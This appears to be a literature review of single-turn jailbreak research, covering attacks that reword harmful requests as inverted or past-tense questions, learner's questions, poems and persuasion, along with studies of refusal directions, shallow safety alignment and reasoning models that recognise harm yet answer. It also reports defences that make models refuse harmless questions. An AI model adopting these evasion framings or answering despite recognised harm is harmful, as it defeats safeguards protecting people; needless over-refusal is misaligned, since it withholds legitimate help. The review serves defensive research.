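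Sachdeva and colleagues found that the defences add less than a second to each request, but they did not measure how many harmless questions the defences refuse. They could have measured this with XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions written to expose overcautious refusals, but they used only its unsafe questions.

Reverse Thinking could lead models to refuse many legitimate requests. It instructs the model to treat a request as unsafe if the answer could enable harm "even in an edge case", and much ordinary security advice would fail that test. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 refused every part of an inverted question about burglary, including the part about securing a home. Gemma 2, using the Intent-Aware defence, refused to explain how to spread misinformation but still offered general advice on countering it. The library would want a response like Gemma 2's, one that helps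 with writing the review but leaves out the contrasting example.

Other intention-based defences face the same trade-off. *SAID* (2025) describes one that rejects a request if any intention in it looks unsafe. This makes a hidden purpose harder to miss, but one mistaken judgement is enough to block a harmless request. *SAID* reports, however, that performance on harmless tasks remained competitive. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes training models to identify a request's intention before answering. One variant gave better protection but made the model much less useful.

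Nobody appears to have published tests of POATE, REDA or Sachdeva and colleagues' two defences on models released in 2026. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) retests POATE, but again on Llama 3.1 8B. It reports success rates of 53% and 46% for the high-threat requests in two other test sets, and says a defence called Soteria reduced these rates to 33% and 13%.

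The nearest evidence on newer models comes from other attacks. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares four of them on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With one request per goal, the best averaged a 19% success rate, and none of the others reached 5%. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks, including Wu and colleagues' but not POATE or REDA. Their version of Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 80% of requests to GPT-4, compared with the 92% originally reported. Across all 30 attacks, the average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. But success rates for individual attacks on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%, so the lower average does not show that the model would resist an inverted question.

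## Changes of frame: tense, purpose, genre and persuasion

A change of frame alters the apparent setting of a request but not the information sought. The library reader who wants the murderer's name might ask how people in the 1930s learned who did it, pose as a student of detective fiction, write the question as a poem, or claim to be the novelist's sister. A full answer to any of these requests would name the murderer.

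Luo and Han found that the well-known frame of telling a model to play a fixed persona that ignores the rules now does worse than a plain request on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers have had more success with frames based on tense, purpose, genre and persuasion.

### The past tense

A harmful request phrased as a question about how people once did something looks like a question about history. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as past-tense questions. They tried each request up to 20 times, with a new rewrite each time, and counted it as a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful.

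GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests. Rewording the requests in the past tense raised this to 57% with one attempt and 88% with twenty. Repetition explains little of the increase, since Luo and Han sent the same 100 direct requests to GPT-4o and only 8% succeeded within 36 tries.

Only 88% of the requests succeeded within twenty attempts. If every request had a 57% chance on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded, so some requests must have worked almost every time and others almost never. An attacker whose first attempt fails has therefore probably picked one of the harder requests.

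Besides changing the tense, the rewriting turned commands into questions and attributed the harmful act to unnamed people in the past instead of the user. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment in the future tense to test whether the past tense mattered. Within 20 attempts, future-tense rewrites succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o, so much of the effect on that model did not depend on the past tense. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the future tense succeeded on only 5% of requests, compared with 53% for the past tense. In the paper's appendix, the past-tense instructions appear where the future-tense ones should be, presumably by mistake, so it is hard to check that the two sets of questions were otherwise alike.

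Rephrasing in the past tense worked on nearly all requests about hacking and fraud for most models, and less often on those about harassment and disinformation. It also worked less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. A question about history can draw out general knowledge, but it is an awkward way to ask for new writing.

Some of the successful answers were probably not very useful. The success rate on GPT-4o was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, but 65% with a second judge, Llama 3 70B, which was instructed to count only answers with specific details. The gap was wider on o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, where the rates were 78% and 50%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that o1 models sometimes gave general advice, for example on how to write an article when the original request was for the article itself.

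Fine-tuning can block the past-tense attack, but it can also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the attack's success rate on new requests fell from 74% to zero, but the model refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, the attack still succeeded 24% of the time, and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests.

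A follow-up, *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), applies the past tense to image generators. Its iterative attack, PAST2HARM, strengthens the historical setting after each refusal and asks for something worse after each success. The headline success rates are 83% on Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% on the open model SD-XL. The paper also gives 66% for the adaptive attack on SD-XL, probably with a different number of attempts. A single past-tense request succeeded about 34% of the time on average, and adapting to the replies raised this to 62%. These results do not establish whether the text models of 2026 still answer past-tense questions that they would refuse in the present tense.

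### A learner's questions

An attacker can also change the apparent purpose of a request. *A Simple and Efficient Jailbreak Method Exploiting LLMs’ Helpfulness* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called HILL, which rewrites a harmful command as questions that a curious learner might ask about the same subject. For example, a library reader might ask what makes a mystery novel's solution surprising and how the clues lead to it, and a thorough answer would reveal the murderer.

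Luo and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 50 harmful requests, had people check that each version kept its original intent, and sent each version once to 22 models. The average request succeeded on 16.5 of the models, or 75%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the most resistant, with fewer than 20% of the requests succeeding.

This count is based only on a check for stock refusal phrases. GPT-5 also judged 96% of the answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 to be harmful, along with 86% from DeepSeek-V3 and 80% from Qwen3-32B. But an answer counted as harmful if it contained any harmful or relevant material related to the original goal, so a general explanation could pass. In a separate test, GPT-4 rated how practical the successful answers from 12 vulnerable models were, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.38, between a so-so answer and a good one.

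Stating an innocent purpose made little difference. Luo and colleagues found that openings mentioning academic curiosity, a film or a hypothetical scenario all worked about equally well. Leaving out the opening sometimes worked just as well, so the learner's questions alone seem to have been enough.

A control experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests why. They made harmless versions of the 50 requests by adding a "not" or changing a noun, so that a request about a bomb became one about a bomb-shaped cake. Several models refused these about 20 percentage points more often than HILL's harmful requests. The models apparently reacted more to alarming words than to what the user wanted. Telling a model to analyse the user's intention first, much as in one of Sachdeva and colleagues' defences, did not solve the problem, because most models then answered fewer of the harmless requests as well.

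### Verse and scholarship

Rewriting a request in a literary genre can remove most of its original wording. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian for *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. Each poem describes a harmful task through metaphor and ends with an explicit instruction. A library reader might write a few lines about a locked study and a guilty hand, then ask whose hand it was.

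Bisconti and colleagues sent 20 requests written as poems to 25 models, once per model, and got a harmful answer 62% of the time. GPT-5 nano resisted all 20 poems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted none. They do not report how the models responded to the same requests in prose, so this experiment alone cannot show how much the verse contributed.

A larger experiment did compare poems with the original requests. The model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote 1,200 requests in verse, using five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. The requests came from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. The average success rate was 8% for the originals and 43% for the poems.

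The effect varied widely between models. Success rose from 9% to 77% on DeepSeek V3.1 but only from 1% to 6% on GPT-5, and it fell from 2.3% to 0.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The title calls poetry "universal". Poetry did not work on every model, but the word is fair if it means that one method works for many kinds of request, since the average success rate was at least 36% in each of the 12 categories of harm.

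Within the GPT-5 and Claude families, the smallest models were the most resistant to prompts written as poetry. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to, which would resemble the results with ciphers, or may refuse strange prompts.

The same research group later tested styles other than poetry. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate requests in five styles: a cyberpunk tale, bureaucratic prose, a fragmented text, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 models, the attack success rate was 3.84% for plain requests and 55.75% for the benchmark as a whole. The theological debate worked best, at 65%, and the memoir worst, at 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model, with a 9% attack success rate, compared with 30% for GPT-5.4 and 81% for Gemini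 3 Flash.

Each of these rewritings changes the genre and also gives the model a scholarly task, such as resolving the debate or analysing the memoir's narrator, that it cannot complete without stating the hidden content. A model might therefore give a harmful answer because it is focused on completing the task, whatever the style of the text.

Some models took part in both studies, which allows a rough comparison:

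| Model | Plain requests | Automatically converted poems | Humanities rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

The first two columns of figures come from Bisconti and colleagues and the last from Galisai and colleagues. Poetry had little effect on the first two models, but the humanities rewritings affected them strongly. The added tasks may have caused this difference, or the scoring may have been more lenient towards the attack.

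Both studies used three model judges and took the majority vote. In the later study, the judges saw each answer without the request and had instructions to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. That rule probably raised scores more for the rewritten requests than for the plain ones, because most replies to plain requests were presumably clear refusals, whereas a long essay on an imaginary theological debate leaves more room for doubt. All three judges were also among the 31 models tested.

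### Persuasion

A request can also put social pressure on a model. For *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published by the Wharton School, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. They tested seven principles of influence from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Each persuasive prompt had a control prompt of similar length and tone that left out the principle. In a library, for example, a test of authority might compare a stranger asking how a book ends with a famous critic asking the same thing.

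Meincke and colleagues ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the prompt appeals to | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert is asking | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder request | 47% | 83% |
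| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The person asking is family | 23% | 45% |

Commitment had the largest effect, but it needs an earlier exchange, so it cannot produce a single-query jailbreak. Excluding commitment, the average success rate rises from 34% to 46%, an increase of about 12 percentage points rather than 16. These are success rates for individual conversations, so repeated attempts do not inflate them.

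The matched controls make this the cleanest of the framing experiments, but they answer a slightly different question from an attacker's, which is whether persuasion works better than simply asking. Judging by the published example, the control for commitment was the bare question, and models complied with it 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. The elaborate scenes in those prompts may have made the requests look suspicious and reduced compliance, and persuasion may have reversed only part of that reduction.

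Meincke and colleagues used a pilot to select substances that models neither always refused nor always described, which left room for persuasion to change the outcome. Persuasion could have much less effect on requests that a model almost never answers.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, tested the older GPT-4o mini and found that compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%. Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in 2026 to newer models that reason before answering and to a harder request, since the earlier study also included a request to insult the user. The newer models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them.

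### How much the frame explains

The measured success of PAP, an older persuasion attack, can depend heavily on the test. PAP uses a language model to rewrite requests with persuasive arguments. Luo and Han allowed it 80 queries per goal, and it succeeded on 41% of goals against GPT-4o but only 3% against Claude Sonnet 4. With the same budget, plain requests succeeded on 11% of goals against GPT-4o and 9% against Claude, so persuasion lowered the success rate on Claude. In the HILL study, which sent each prompt once, GPT-5 judged PAP successful on 54% of requests to Claude 4. The two tests used different requests and judges, and perhaps different versions of Claude 4. But a success rate 18 times as high with a fraction of the attempts suggests that the judges, the requests or both strongly affected the results.

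Bisconti and colleagues checked their model judges more carefully than most. People labelled 600 of roughly 60,000 answers and largely agreed with the judges. However, the scoring rules counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the answer contained no instructions. A model could therefore fail for willingly interpreting a poem, even if it revealed nothing useful.

Even if the scores are right, the frame may not cause the effect, because rewriting a request also changes its vocabulary. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to separate the effects of frame and vocabulary with 30 pairs of poems and prose requests on the open model Qwen3-14B. They removed one poetic device at a time from the poems and added it to the prose. Removing rhyme led the model to refuse 5 of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to the prose produced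 7 new harmful answers, but only because the researchers had to replace alarming words to make the lines rhyme.

They then tested vocabulary. Moving the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems changed whether the model answered safely, but substituting fairly neutral terms did not. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single poetic device is enough, and that these jailbreaks combine an unusual style with the loss of explicit harmful words. This fits the HILL study, where models often refused harmless requests that contained alarming words.

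A rewritten request may also ask for more than the original did. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 converted about 1,200 AILuminate requests into verse, and the rate of unsafe answers rose from 10% to 47%. But the model was instructed to make each poem ask for practical guidance. A request for an opinion or a general explanation would therefore have become a request for instructions, and a more harmful answer would be partly due to the more harmful question. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average.

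In a smaller set of 20 pairs labelled by hand, 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose requests drew unsafe answers. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of verse, but an effect as large as the one in the automatic conversions would probably have been visible.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of many kinds of single-turn attack, found a modest average effect. It applied 11 attacks to 264 requests on eight open models, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play and fixed templates were among the most effective attacks. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, possibly because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Such refusals could also explain why writing requests as poetry lowered the attack success rate on Claude Haiku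 4.5.

Maple and colleagues also found that model judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. They planned a twelfth attack, based on content framing and deception, but left it out of the results because of a limitation in their automated evaluator. Their averages therefore omit the category closest to HILL's innocent-looking questions.

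## Why safety training misses a reworded request

A reversed question, an inverted question and a poem are very different requests, but each can make the library's assistant reveal the murderer's name. Researchers disagree about why refusal training misses such requests. The assistant may not detect that the reader wants the ending. It may detect this and answer anyway, because its training also rewards doing what readers ask. Or it may have learned little more than to begin with an apology, in which case it goes on to answer once its reply has begun some other way.

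Different evidence would support each explanation. If the model doesn't detect that the reworded request is harmful, its internal activity should resemble its response to a harmless question, and training on more wordings should help. If it detects the harm and still answers, researchers should be able to find signs of this in its internal activity. If its refusals depend on the opening words of its reply, anything that changes those words should lead it to give the rest of the answer.

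### Two gaps in training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that much later work builds on. In the first, mismatched generalisation, a model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can understand kinds of request that its safety training never covered. In the second, competing objectives, developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two goals against the third.

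Wei and colleagues tested for competing objectives by telling GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement, which a refusal would be unlikely to follow. This worked on 7 of 32 harmful requests, compared with 2 when the opening was a plain greeting. Instructions that ruled out the usual refusal phrases worked on 8, and the opposite instructions worked on none.

The test of mismatched generalisation used Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read it. GPT-4 could, and it gave harmful answers to 11 of the 32 requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64. Encoding only the request worked 3 times and encoding only the answer worked twice, so unfamiliar input is not the whole explanation. An answer in Base64 also can't begin with the ordinary words of a refusal, which may make refusing less likely.

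The results for Anthropic's Claude v1.3 fit well with the idea that safety training has narrow coverage. The model refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, but one combination of other techniques succeeded on 27 of the 32 requests. At least one of 28 attacks worked for every request.

Wei and colleagues call this evidence indirect, since they could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. An attack designed around a hypothesis can also work for some other reason, and the attacks on tense, purpose and genre show how hard it is to match an attack with one cause:

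| Kind of attack | Explanation that fits best | What fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and reversed text | Mismatched generalisation | GPT-4 also gave unsafe answers when a prompt mentioned a cipher but used plain language |
| Past tense and poetry | Mismatched generalisation | The rewriting often changed more than the tense or genre |
| Personas and dictated openings | Competing objectives | Claude v1.3 refused all the role-play attacks, so training can settle the conflict |
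| Claims of a good purpose | Competing objectives | HILL's learner's questions sometimes worked just as well without a stated purpose |

Inverted questions probably involve both causes. The wording is unusual, and a model that refuses it also has to refuse the harmless half.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) both classify requests framed as education or research under competing objectives. The HILL result makes that classification doubtful. If the stated purpose adds little, the attack may work because the questions no longer resemble the ones the model learned to refuse. The *Taxonomy* acknowledges that the reasons for specific failures "remain insufficiently understood".

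### Refusals that depend on the first words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. They compared versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with and without safety training by giving both versions the same harmful answers and measuring how much their predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

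Even models without safety training rarely gave harmful answers when their responses were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot." With that opening, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%, and Gemma's fell from 85% to 1%. The models could evidently continue a refusal without safety training, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by getting a model to start one.

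The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. The model then passes any test of plain requests. But a prompt that raises the first factor gets the entire answer.

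Qi and colleagues tested the safety-trained Llama 2 by writing the start of a harmful answer and letting the model finish it. The model produced harmful content 42% of the time when they supplied five tokens and 57% of the time when they supplied 40.

Ordinary training rarely corrects this weakness. People don't naturally write examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and a model that already refuses from the first word seldom produces them. Qi and colleagues made 256 such examples and trained Llama 2 on them, together with harmless material. The five-token attack then succeeded 3% of the time, and the model lost only a little general usefulness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, staged training suppressed the text 2.7 times as strongly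 as the standard method.

A library reader normally can't write the assistant's first words, so a reworded question can only change them indirectly. Qi and colleagues tested supplied openings, changes to the settings that control random word choice, and suffixes, which are strings of characters that a program optimises to produce an agreeable opening. They did not test rewording. Their account explains why a model that has begun to answer a past-tense question doesn't stop halfway, but not why the past tense made it start answering instead of refusing.

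The required form of the answer may matter too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) presents evidence that models are less likely to refuse when they must reply with only the letter of a multiple-choice option, which leaves no room for an opening apology.

### The refusal direction

Another line of research looks inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these numbers over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

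r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible internal states. Arditi and colleagues selected the most effective such direction in each of 13 open chat models. They erased it by replacing each internal state x with x − r̂(r̂ · x), where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The models then stopped refusing many harmful requests. When r was added instead, models began to refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

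Only someone who controls the model's internals can do this, and the library's readers cannot. But the result implies that a rewording should work if it keeps the model's activity along r low. Arditi and colleagues tested this with one optimised suffix on the small model Qwen 1.8B. Adding the suffix to 128 harmful requests reduced activity along r to about the level of harmless requests, but adding a random suffix of the same length did not. The parts of the model that contribute most to the refusal signal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This is weak evidence about fluent rewordings because it comes from one meaningless string and one model.

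Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. It found several that work independently, as well as cones in which every direction controls refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related replies, including those to harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. The activation directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any one of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing the direction for harmful requests still left the model refusing roughly 30 to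 50% of incomplete or impossible ones.

The single direction is therefore useful in experiments, but it does not fully explain how a model comes to refuse. A wording that lowers activity along one direction may still trigger a refusal through another.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. The distinction matters for reworded requests, because a model that fails to detect the harm needs a different remedy from one that detects it and answers anyway.

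Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, measured a model's internal activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting markers that follow it. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer looked like other harmful requests at the first position, but like other answered requests at the second. Activity at the first position therefore seems to reflect how harmful the request is, and activity at the second whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

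Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a user's request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the normal answer is "No". Pushing the model's activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing it along the refusal direction did not.

Researchers found that some jailbreaks reduce a model's refusal signal while its harmfulness signal stays high. In a post about the work, they report that a detector based on Qwen2's own harmfulness signal caught 75% of persuasion prompts, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. A model that yields to persuasion may therefore have recognised that the request was harmful, as the competing objectives explanation would predict.

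In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for separating the explanations, because they measured both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal in three kinds of successful jailbreak. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompts that assign the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, which fits competing objectives. Prompts that hide a request in program code suppressed both signals and looked much like harmless prompts, which fits mismatched generalisation.

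With the third kind, rewordings by an iterative attack called PAIR, the harmfulness signal was low, as one would expect if rewording hides the harm. The refusal signal was active, but the model answered anyway. It should have refused if that signal alone controlled refusal. The result is easier to understand if refusal has several mechanisms, as Wollschläger and colleagues and Joad and colleagues found.

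Chua and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal returned in the first 32 tokens of the answers, strongly for the personas and the PAIR rewordings and more weakly for code. By then the model had begun to comply, and it kept going, much as Qi and colleagues' account predicts. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that the internal harm signal grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. That signal appears mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and is much weaker in the text of the answer.

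Based on their finding, Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, both while the model reads the request and while it writes the answer. This cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its former level on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both are small open models, and commercial models with more safety training could fail differently.

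### Why the first wording can work

Almost any random string of the same length as an optimised suffix would do nothing, so an attacker has to run a long automated search to find one that works. If a share p of the possible wordings works, an attacker who picks one at random succeeds the first time with probability p and needs 1/p tries on average, which is 10,000 tries if one wording in 10,000 works.

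Rewording a request takes much less effort when it exploits a gap that covers many possible wordings. If safety training never covered questions about the past, nearly any past-tense question falls in the gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense rewrites fit this well, since more than half worked on GPT-4o at the first attempt without any tuning to that model. An attacker who exploits competing objectives has a similarly wide choice of wordings, since many different instructions can make a refusal an unhelpful reply. If safety depends on the first few tokens of the answer, the rewording only has to change the probabilities of those tokens.

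Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) argue in *CodeMimicry* that such a gap exists for program code. They use the term "safety generalization lag" to describe how models have become highly skilled with code while their safety training still consists mostly of ordinary language. Their attack, which presents a harmful request as a programming task, succeeded on the first attempt 75.5% of the time across eight commercial and open models. The success rate rose to 96% within five attempts, with an average of 1.51 queries. Liang and colleagues infer that the weakness forms "a broad and easily accessible region".

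In the study, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted FlipAttack and PAIR completely, but CodeMimicry succeeded on 90% of the same requests. As with Claude v1.3 three years earlier, resistance to some formats did not carry over to another.

Other results from the study suggest that the region is less uniform. Each prompt includes a fixed instruction, and paraphrasing that instruction lowered the success rate on GPT-4o from 90% to 72%. With three cruder variants, the rate was between 32% and 40%. The wording of the first attempt was also far from random, because a capable model, DeepSeek-R1, drafted each prompt.

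Liang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama 3 8B and found that successful attacks resembled harmless code, while failed ones did not. But they measured this activity at the last token of the prompt, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, it reflects whether the model will refuse. Successful attacks would look like harmless code there even if the model had recognised the harm, so the finding does not show that the model missed it.

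Adding examples of a reworded request to safety training doesn't always fix the problem. It nearly did when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 to refuse past-tense requests. But training a Llama model on CodeMimicry prompts only lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 62%, which suggests that missing examples aren't the only problem. Circuit Breaker, a defence that changes the model's internal activity, lowered the rate to 8%. The comparison favours defences that act on what the model represents over those that add training examples one format at a time.

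The size of these gaps depends on the model, and the newest models Liang and colleagues tested date from 2025. Franco's fixed disguises almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8, so p is close to zero for those disguises, and an attacker would need a format that the developer has not yet covered.

### What reasoning changes

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that larger models would not solve either problem. They thought competing objectives probably result from the training goals rather than a model's size. Mismatched generalisation could even get worse, because scale widens what a model can understand without necessarily widening what it refuses. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Models that reason before answering might come closer to this, since they can use their full ability to work out what a request is for.

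Reasoning can expose a disguised request, as it did with Rivasseau's invented ciphers. At the library, an assistant that first restated a reader's poem as "this person wants to know who the murderer is" would have a much easier decision.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) offers indirect evidence from TEMPEST, a multi-turn attack that runs several conversations in parallel and adapts to each refusal. The attack succeeded on 97% of 100 harmful goals against Kimi K2 but only 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version with the same architecture. The two models are separate releases and may differ in training as well as in reasoning. The result also may not apply to single-query jailbreaks, because a long conversation gives a model more clues to the user's purpose than a single message does.

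Young also lists studies with conflicting results. In one, attacks succeeded slightly less often against DeepSeek-R1 (35%) than against its non-reasoning counterpart (39%). In another, reasoning models were consistently safer with their reasoning turned off. Young suggests that the choice of attack may explain the conflict, because studies that find reasoning makes models less safe often use attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

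Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct first judgement. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several reasoning models 2,000 prompts from the test set WildJailbreak and examined the written reasoning behind the unsafe answers. Another model judged that in nearly 80% of these cases, the reasoning model had identified the risk at the start and answered anyway. Mao and colleagues call this "self-jailbreak". For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

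In 37 to 41% of the self-jailbreaks, depending on the model, the reasoning led to an innocent interpretation of the request. The library's assistant, for example, might note that the reader is asking for the ending, then suppose that they have probably finished the book. More often, in 57 to 59% of cases, the reasoning treated a warning as sufficient, and the model gave the harmful answer along with one. In the library example, the assistant would announce a spoiler and then name the murderer.

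These shares break down the failures but don't measure how often the models failed, and Mao and colleagues did not run the same models with reasoning turned off, so their results don't show that reasoning makes a model less safe overall. The results suggest that failing to recognise harm was the smaller problem for these models, but that could change with prompts that hide their purpose better than WildJailbreak's.

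Mao and colleagues also trained models on corrected reasoning, which kept the initial recognition of risk and rewrote the steps in which the model had explained it away. On Qwen3-32B, the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts fell from 35% to 3%, while the average score on mathematics, science and programming tests fell by less than one point.

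## Counting the queries an attack takes

The same attack can have a success rate of 20% or 89%, depending on how many tries a test allows and how the researchers combine the results.

### Three formulas for one name

Luo and Han set out three formulas that researchers all call the attack success rate. Suppose a test has D goals and makes N attempts at each. Let I(d, n) be 1 if the judge counts attempt n at goal d as a success, and 0 otherwise. The average rate gives every attempt equal weight:

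ASR(average) = (1 / DN) Σ_d Σ_n I(d, n).

The rate within N attempts counts a goal as achieved if at least one attempt works:

ASR(within N) = (1 / D) Σ_d max_n I(d, n).

Some attacks come in several versions, such as FlipAttack with its different ways of reversing text. For these, researchers often count a goal as achieved if any version v works:

ASR(any version) = (1 / D) Σ_d max_v I(d, v).

If a reworded question gets the library's assistant to reveal an ending 20% of the time, the average success rate stays near 20% however often readers send it, but the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Ten different wordings that each work 20% of the time would give the same 89% chance and also take up to ten requests.

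Some goals are much easier than others, as the past-tense results suggested, so real attempts are not independent in this way. Luo and Han's control runs show the same pattern more sharply. Plain harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded on 4.9% of tries. If every goal had had that chance on each try, about 84 of the 100 goals would have succeeded at least once in 36 tries, but only 8 did. Those 8 must have succeeded on about 61% of their tries on average.

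A monitor that suspends accounts after several failures would mostly have caught people who were not going to succeed. Someone pursuing one of the eight easy goals had about a 61% chance of getting an answer on the first try, with no refusal on record, while someone pursuing any of the other 92 would have collected 36 refusals and no answer.

Earlier attempts can also affect later ones. Luo and Han note that a provider may apply stricter filters to an account with repeated violations, which would make later attempts from that account less likely to work than the first.

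### Nineteen attacks on fixed budgets

Before testing combinations of defences, Luo and Han tested 19 attacks on six models with 100 harmful goals. Each family of attacks had a fixed budget of 5, 15, 36 or 80 requests per goal, and the versions of an attack shared its budget. A goal counted as achieved if any request within the budget worked.

| Attack | Requests allowed per goal | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
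|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 7% | 5% |
| Fixed personas (best of three) | 5 | 0% | 1% |
| Fixed template with an optimised suffix | 15 | 9% | 44% |
| Plain request | 36 | 8% | 6% |
| FlipAttack | 36 | 80% | 0% |
| SequentialBreak, a fixed template | 36 | 98% | 60% |
| Plain request | 80 | 11% | 9% |
| TAP, an iterative attack | 80 | 36% | 17% |

FlipAttack achieved 80% of the goals on GPT-4o by sending six versions of the attack six times each, or 36 requests per goal. Sending each version once achieved 54%. That figure still reflects six requests per goal, so it overstates what an attacker could expect from one. On Claude Sonnet 4, none of the requests worked, even with repetition.

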